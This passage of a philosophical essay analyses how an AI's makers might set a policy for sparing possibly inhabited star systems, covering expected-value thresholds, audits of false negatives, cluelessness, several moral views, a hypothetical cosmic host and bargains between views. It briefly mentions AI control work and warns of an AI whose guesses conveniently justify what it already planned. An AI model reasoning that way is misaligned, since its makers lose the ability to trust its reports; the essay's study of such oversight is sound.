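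Another civilization might take the systems while the AI waits. Suppose this rival would create nothing of value there and would destroy any inhabitants. For each of the million systems that the rival takes, the loss is 1 unit of forgone value plus an expected 1 unit of harm to possible inhabitants. If the AI's study would otherwise settle the question, waiting is still better than acting now as long as rivals would take less than about 47 percent of the systems. This share could be high near a contested frontier and close to zero deep inside the AI's own territory. Two civilizations might each destroy the natives for fear that the other will act first, even though both would prefer to study them. An agreement between the civilizations could therefore be worth more than any amount of research.

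According to the OECD's discussion, a policy's costs can be as irreversible as its benefits, as when people invest in fishing fleets, which have no other use. Similarly, a decision to spare machines that can spread to other stars is irreversible unless the AI confines them during the study.

### A policy that destroys the evidence against it

Suppose the AI spares 10,000 flagged systems and uses 990,000. It keeps studying the spared systems and eventually finds that 9,000 of them contain only minerals. If 5 percent of the systems it used were inhabited, there were also 49,500 false negatives. But the AI has taken those planets apart and will never find out, so its records will list 9,000 false positives and no false negatives.

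An AI that tried to learn from these records would conclude that it was being too cautious. It would raise the threshold and destroy more inhabited systems, and its records would look better because they would show fewer false positives. Banks have a similar problem, since they never see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, but theirs is milder because they can lend to a few of those applicants to find out.

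The makers can have the AI do something similar. Before using a batch of systems, it could pick 1,000 at random from those selected for use under the policy, spare them, and study them closely. If 1 percent of the batch were inhabited, an accurate study would find about ten inhabited systems in the sample, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 23,000. The AI should also keep detailed recordings of every planet it uses, so that a better theory could later reveal mistakes. Finding a mistake wouldn't bring anyone back, but it could keep the AI from repeating it in the next million systems.

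An audit that uses the original criterion will miss the same minds that the policy missed. If the criterion is that only living cells can feel, an AI auditor will find no living cells in the sample and report no problem. The audit should therefore use different criteria and preferably have different designers. Using rival criteria in audits is better than assigning them to separate regions, because a disagreement between them then leads to more study rather than a lost region.

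The makers can test for this failure by asking how many false negatives the AI could have discovered. If the AI reports none in a million systems but has not audited any of the systems it used, its report is no evidence that the policy is safe.

### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

All of these calculations cover only possibilities the makers have considered. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that possibilities nobody has considered can make it impossible to say which of two strategies has better consequences overall.

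We can describe the distant future only in broad categories, such as "the natives survive and settle other stars", each of which covers many different futures. We also need a catch-all for possibilities we haven't thought of. DiGiovanni thinks that our evidence doesn't support any single value for categories this vague, so we should estimate a range instead. One strategy is then better than another only if it does better under every reasonable choice of numbers. If it does better under some and worse under others, the two are incomparable.

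Suppose the makers are choosing between sparing every system with at least a 1 percent chance of containing moral patients and sparing only those with at least a 10 percent chance. The lower threshold protects more natives. It is better by 5 units on some reasonable assumptions, where those natives become wise neighbors, and worse by 3 on others, where they become cruel. The two policies are incomparable. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better. But improving the lower threshold by 1 unit only changes the range of its advantage from between −3 and 5 to between −2 and 6, so it could still be better or worse.

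DiGiovanni's own example is AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. Under one set of guesses, work on AI control improves the future by 0.0058 units. If only the guessed value of a future shaped by fairly benevolent humans changes, from 2 to 0.2, the same work makes the future worse by 0.0122 units.

DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that not knowing whether unforeseen benefits outweigh unforeseen harms is no reason to think they cancel out, as the possible pains and pleasures of rocks seemed to. Each new consideration we discover should also change our expectations about those still undiscovered. And we have no reason to think the ones we have found are a fair sample, since people tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that favor what they already want to do.

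This is a strong argument against precise estimates of what a civilization will do with a thousand stars over billions of years. It is less convincing as a reason to suspend judgment about every attribution policy, partly because its test is so strict. If 999 sets of assumptions favored one policy and a single extreme set favored the other, the policies would be incomparable, just as if the sets had split evenly. DiGiovanni could reply that we can't settle the question by counting sets of assumptions, and that nobody knows how to weigh them. But if we can tell reasonable assumptions from unreasonable ones, we can probably also tell that some reasonable ones are more plausible than others. The EA Forum invited responses to the argument for its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026, and the dispute remains unresolved.

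An AI that spares a star system can still respond to possibilities it discovers later. DiGiovanni mentions saving resources until things are clearer as an option that some people might accept even if they accept much of the argument. But waiting may not avoid the problem. It also has unforeseen effects, and even after a thousand years of study, the AI might find that its best option was incomparable with what it would have done anyway. The case for waiting is strongest for an isolated system that nobody else is likely to reach, because delay there has few ways to affect anything outside it.

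DiGiovanni also stresses that the argument applies only to judgments about total consequences and leaves other reasons in place, such as compassion and rules against dishonesty. If the AI cannot tell whether destroying the natives would be better or worse for the universe over billions of years, it may still know that doing so would kill ten billion of them this year. A rule against killing people without a very good reason would then require the AI to spare them, because a guess about the far future is not such a reason.

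This favors sparing most clearly when R is as speculative as the rest of the distant future. It is less decisive if the AI could have trillions of happy minds running on the planet's light within a year, because that benefit would be near and fairly predictable. The makers would then have to decide whether creating those minds could justify the killing.

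## Testing the policy against different moral views

The threshold p* = R/H depends on which losses count, and people with different moral views disagree about that. The AI's makers should test one case under several views and see where the verdict changes.

Suppose an AI finds ten billion beings on an Earth-like planet and estimates a 1 percent chance that they are moral patients. If they are, each has a life as good as a human's. Left alone, their population would stay at ten billion for the star's remaining five billion years. The AI could leave them their planet and the starlight that reaches it, or kill them painlessly and use that light to power simulated minds. It can use the rest of the star system either way.

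Over five billion years, the light would support 2.25 × 10^23 simulated lives of a century each, compared with 5 × 10^17 lives for the natives and their descendants.

| Moral view | R | H if the AI kills the natives painlessly | Verdict at a 1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 2.25 × 10^23 lives | 5 × 10^17 lives | Take the light |
| Strict suffering-focused view | About zero | Zero or negative | Killing may even be better than sparing |
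| Strict person-affecting view | About zero | 5 × 10^9 lives | Spare |
| Diminishing returns | About zero if the AI already has many stars | Depends on whether harms diminish too | Spare, if they don't |
| Rights-based view | Gives nobody a claim | A wrong, with no agreed size | Depends on what a chance of a right requires |

### The total view

On the total view, the simulated lives count in full, even though nobody would exist to miss out on them if they were never created. The threshold is still 450,000, so the AI should take the light.

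If value grows in proportion to resources, each additional star adds as much value as the first, so having many stars already doesn't weaken this conclusion. Forethought points out that, on this view, an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible in the galaxies within reach.

The total view doesn't rule out exploitation either. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) describes the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The total view ranks any population of people with wonderful lives below some other population in which many people suffer terribly and a far larger number have lives barely worth living. An AI following this view could torture the natives if that supported enough mildly pleasant lives.

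### Suffering-focused views

The strictest suffering-focused view gives happiness no weight, so failing to create happy minds is no loss. R is then zero unless the AI could use the light to prevent suffering elsewhere.

H also shrinks, which weakens the apparent case for sparing the natives. Killing them painlessly causes no suffering and prevents whatever suffering they and their descendants would have had. H is then negative, as it was for bad lives on the total view, so the AI has a reason to destroy the planet. Raising the chance that the natives are moral patients from 1 percent to 100 percent makes this reason a hundred times stronger, although we would expect a higher chance to protect them.

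The verdict on exploitation is the opposite. If the AI runs copies of the natives and those copies may suffer, H is enormous and R is close to zero, so even a tiny chance of suffering is enough to forbid the practice.

People with suffering-focused views can reply that most of them don't hold the strictest version. Someone can prioritize preventing suffering and also accept a rule against killing, or count a frustrated wish to go on living as a harm. Either addition would count against killing natives who have plans. They can also note that the total view recommends killing the natives in this case. That is a fair reply to a utilitarian, but it won't persuade a critic who believes in rights.

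There is also a good practical reason not to act on the conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that people who want to reduce suffering could benefit from trading with people who have other values. A group known to favor destroying inhabited planets would probably find few trading partners.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes some less strict views, on which nobody has to fill the future with happiness, but the future's total welfare must not fall below zero. On such a view, an AI that had accidentally created 10^20 miserable lives, each as bad as a good life is good, would have a strong reason to create about 10^20 happy ones to offset them, and little reason to create more. The makers therefore can't treat R as zero on these views until they know how much suffering the expansion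 has caused.

### Person-affecting views

Jan Narveson's slogan for person-affecting views is that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On these views, nobody is worse off if the AI never creates the simulated minds. The natives already exist, and killing them would take away the 5 × 10^9 lives' worth of time they have left. If there is a 1 percent chance that they are moral patients, the expected loss is 5 × 10^7 lives. With R at about zero, the AI should spare them even if that chance is one in a trillion.

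R would be higher if the AI gave the light to people who already exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that a digital mind running faster would fit more years of experience into each calendar year. But existing people can use only a limited amount of light. If ten billion of them ran a million times faster than a human brain, and their power needs rose in proportion, together they would use a billionth of one star's output, so an AI with many stars would not need the natives' light.

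The makers also have to decide whose existence counts, and when. They may write the policy 100,000 years before a probe arrives, when neither the natives it will meet nor the settlers have been born. If only people alive at the time of the decision count, the makers have no reason to protect the natives, though the AI will have one when it arrives. The makers can avoid this inconsistency by counting everyone who will exist regardless of what they choose, which includes the natives but not the settlers, whose existence depends on that choice.

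Even then, H excludes the natives' descendants, because they will exist only if the AI spares the planet. So it would be acceptable for the AI to let the natives live out their lives, prevent further births and take the planet a century later, unless the natives minded. Shulman and Bostrom similarly note that a strict person-affecting view implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

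For this reason many people prefer a weaker version that, like McMahan's view, gives existing people some extra weight. But the natives' own lives would have to count about 4.5 quadrillion times as much as new ones for a 1 percent chance that the natives matter to outweigh 2.25 × 10^23 simulated lives.

### Diminishing returns

Bostrom (2024) observes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that human values seem easy to satisfy with limited resources. We would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100, although the two are equally good on the total view.

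Suppose an AI's first thousand stars give it half of all the value it could achieve, and each further thousand gives it half of what remains. After 10,000 stars, all the others together could add less than a tenth of a percent of the total, so the AI would lose almost nothing by giving up the light that falls on one planet.

But the natives' lives may shrink in value too. Forethought distinguishes two ways of capping value. In joint aggregation, we subtract the bad things from the good ones and cap the result. The AI's enormous population of happy minds has already brought the total close to the cap, so losing the natives matters as little as gaining the simulated minds. If R and H are both a trillion times smaller, p* is still 450,000.

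In separate aggregation, good and bad things each have their own scale. This protects the natives if killing them counts as bad in itself, and not merely as the loss of some good lives. Forethought finds separate aggregation more natural, and thinks there is probably no meaningful limit to how much bad things can count. In its example, a civilization has settled all 10^22 stars within reach and devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources, or one star system's worth, to bad things. That is enough to cancel more than half of the value the civilization could have achieved. On such a view, an AI should give up a great many stars to avoid exploiting the inhabitants of one.

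The ceiling also has to apply to what the AI's own civilization adds. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilizations, the AI can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the value curve is nearly straight, so the ratio of R to H is almost the same as on the total view. A ceiling on the civilization's own contribution avoids this problem but, like aversion to making no difference, it can favor options that are worse for the world.

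Returns might also diminish because, on the Saturation View, a life or experience adds less value when many very similar ones already exist. Forethought compares possible experiences to points on a color wheel, each lit by its own lamp. The first few experiences of a kind brighten their region a lot, but the billionth near-copy hardly changes it.

The Saturation View could reverse the total view's conclusion. If the AI already runs 10^25 copies of one very happy mind, another 4.5 × 10^15 copies add almost nothing, while the natives may be the only beings of their kind. But the AI could design a different mind for each place, which would make R large again. By default, the Saturation View also treats suffering in the same way as happiness, so the billionth identical victim would add little to H, even though mass copying is what makes exploitation so dangerous. Forethought admits that the view's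 implications for some very bad worlds are "hard to stomach". The makers could use the view to estimate R, but they would need a better reason than symmetry to use it for H.

### What a 1 percent chance of a right requires

Rights-based views forbid using persons for gain. Nobody has a right to be created, so the simulated minds have no claim against the natives' right to live. If the AI knew the natives were persons, most people with such views would tell it to spare them without calculating R.

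When the chance of moral patienthood is only 1 percent, rights-based views need a further rule about risk. They could forbid any risk of violating a right. Baum describes an ethic with a similar result, in which only alien species matter for their own sake and settling space is wrong if there is any chance of harming them. An AI following such a rule could hardly use anything, because it could almost never completely rule out the presence of life.

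A cutoff avoids this problem. If rights apply only when the chance of persons is at least 5 percent, the AI is allowed to kill the natives. But over a million such systems it will destroy about 10,000 peoples, and its makers will know this before they launch it. Anyone who thinks it wrong to kill even one people for gain will find that hard to accept. Multiplying the wrong by its probability gives a smoother rule, but only if the wrong has a finite size. The wrong then counts as a large H, and the comparison depends on R again.

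A more promising comparison seems to be a demolition crew that sees a 1 percent chance that someone is inside a building. The crew must search first, but if a thorough search finds nobody, it may go ahead, even though no search is perfect. Similarly, an AI would have to study the natives before doing anything irreversible, and prefer any plan that left them unharmed. If the study still left a 1 percent chance that they were moral patients, I think a rights-based view should require the AI to spare the planet, because that would mean giving up less than a billionth of the star's light, and nobody else's rights depend on taking it.

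*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that many rights-based theories forbid taking people's possessions to give them to someone who would benefit more. Under such a theory, if the natives own their planet, the AI can't move them to a better one without their consent. It's less clear that they own the other planets, or starlight that has always gone past them into space.

### Older civilizations and cosmic norms

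Whether or not the natives are moral patients, someone else might care what happens to them. Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These entities might be ancient civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. If the universe is infinite or we live in a simulation, such an entity very likely exists, though it may be far beyond our reach.

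The host could have norms about how newcomers should behave, even in places it doesn't control. It might influence those places by predicting what others will do there and basing its actions in its own territory on those predictions. A young civilization might also meet the host later. These possibilities give an AI a prudential reason to follow the host's norms.

Bostrom thinks there are moral reasons too. If you share a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open, you should respect their wishes even if you are strong enough to close it. And if there are moral truths, much older and wiser minds may know them better than we do.

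Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that other civilizations, especially those of advanced digital minds, may judge us by how we treat simpler minds. On some theories, a being's moral status also rises when beings of higher status care about it, as it may for pets. On these theories, the natives could matter partly because somebody far away cares about them.

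The makers could add this to the comparison. Let q be the chance that a host exists and would object to the killing, and C the resulting loss. Sparing is then better when:

pH + qC > R

However, q depends on five assumptions. Powerful civilizations must exist, agree on norms despite vast distances, and care about places they don't control. Their norms must also give us a reason to comply, and we must be able to find out what those norms are. If each assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 3 percent. Advanced civilizations might instead hide or be indifferent to everyone else.

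Even if the whole chain holds, the host might not want the AI to spare anything. It might object to unused stars, in which case its disapproval belongs in R. Bostrom also allows that more powerful civilizations might have more say over the norms. If so, the norms might reflect strength more than wisdom, and a host that approved of exploitation would give the AI a prudential reason to exploit. The makers should be suspicious if the AI's guesses about the host always support what it already planned to do.

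The idea better supports waiting. Bostrom suggests keeping resources available until we can hear from the host or come closer to its level of understanding, and an AI that spares the natives can still comply with whatever it learns later.

### Adding up the views

The makers may find several of these views plausible. The most obvious way to combine them is to multiply each view's estimate of an option's gain or loss by the makers' confidence in that view, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

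Suppose the AI's makers are 99 percent confident in the strict person-affecting view and 1 percent confident in the total view, and that both views measure value in lives. Weighted by these probabilities, taking the light gains about 2 × 10^21 lives on the total view and loses about 5 × 10^7 on the person-affecting view. The AI should therefore take the light, even if the makers give the total view only a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being right.

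Large stakes don't always favor using a star. If the AI plans to run copies that may suffer, the largest numbers may come from a suffering-focused view, which would then dominate in the same way. The makers can test for domination by raising their confidence in the leading view from 1 percent to 50 percent. If no verdict changes, they are in effect following a single view.

They could instead put the views on a common scale, but the choice of scale can decide the result. Forethought compares two plans for the future:

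| | Near-best future | Good life within the solar system | Extinction | Terrible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious plan | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Forethought evaluates the cautious and ambitious plans using three utilitarian views, one without limits on value, one with an upper limit, and one with both an upper and a lower limit. If all three views assign the same value to the difference between extinction and the best future, the cautious plan is far better. If the views are scaled so that a typical variation in outcomes matters equally on each, the cautious plan is only slightly better. A third method, which matches the views in pairs wherever they seem to agree, strongly favors the ambitious plan.

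Forethought rejects scales based on the best possible future because they give the unlimited view less weight when the reachable universe turns out to be larger. Around the 1920s, astronomers discovered that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using such a scale would then have given the unlimited view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices of a fixed size. It seems absurd that finding more galaxies should make a view nearly irrelevant when that view values galaxies. But without an agreed scale, an AI that adds up the views can give almost any answer.

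### A bargain over inhabited and empty systems

A bargain avoids much of this problem, because people with different views often want different stars. Someone who cares about the natives wants the AI to spare inhabited systems and may not mind what it does with empty ones, while a person who holds the total view wants as many stars as possible but doesn't need any particular one.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a larger example. People with common-sense values could turn the Milky Way into a society they would consider nearly ideal, while total utilitarians settled all the other galaxies. Each group would get almost everything it wanted.

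*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* puts numbers on its compromise between humans and super-beneficiaries by comparing it, as option C, with the two extremes:

| | Humans | Super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that C is about 99.99 percent as good as B on the total view, and may be more than 90 percent as good as A from an ordinary human perspective. The first figure follows if value is proportional to resources. The second requires that giving humans 10,000 times as much would make things no more than about a ninth better for them. That seems plausible, since 0.01 percent of the Sun's light alone is about 220,000 times what Earth receives. But for someone who wanted as many humans as possible, C would be only 0.01 percent as good as A.

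In the case of natives, the loss can be even smaller. If the AI flags only one system in a million, people who hold the total view give up at most a millionth of the stars. The makers could limit the loss by giving each view a share of the stars equal to their confidence in it. If they have 5 percent confidence in views that favor sparing, they could spare up to 5 percent of all systems.

The bargain should include a ban on exploitation. Shulman and Bostrom think any consensus policy should reduce the potential for creating extreme suffering efficiently, even if that leaves humans somewhat worse off. People with suffering-focused views might then accept settling empty stars, if the AI ran only minds that couldn't suffer badly. A deal is much harder with someone who considers every settled star a harm, because each star that one side gains is a loss to the other. Forethought likewise expects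 little benefit from trade between people who each value every additional star as much as the last.

The bargain can also fail if life is common. If the AI has to spare one in ten systems entirely, the 5 percent share is too small. The AI could still protect part of each inhabited system, as long as the natives can tolerate its use of the rest. The makers should also set a minimum probability for flagging a system as inhabited. Otherwise nearly every system will be flagged, leaving almost no empty ones to trade.

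Spared beings that multiply cause a different problem. Shulman and Bostrom warn that an equal income for everyone would soon run out if digital minds could copy themselves freely. Light would run out in the same way if the bargain guaranteed each native a fixed amount. At 1 percent growth a year, ten billion natives would become 10^25 in about 3,500 years, and they would need a whole star even if they ran as efficiently as simulated minds. The bargain should therefore guarantee them a fixed territory and let them decide how many people to support there. If they can leave it, the AI also has to contain them or negotiate a new agreement.

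Finally, the AI has to keep the bargain after it has taken the empty stars. By then, the natives have nothing left to offer, and trillions of settlers could use their light. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold such an arrangement. They also ask whether it is wrong to design minds to agree with us, since many people would object to engineering children's genes for the same purpose. The makers could reduce the need for such minds by building the gap into the design of the star's shell, so that the settlers would have to rebuild the shell to close it and couldn't do so right after a single vote.
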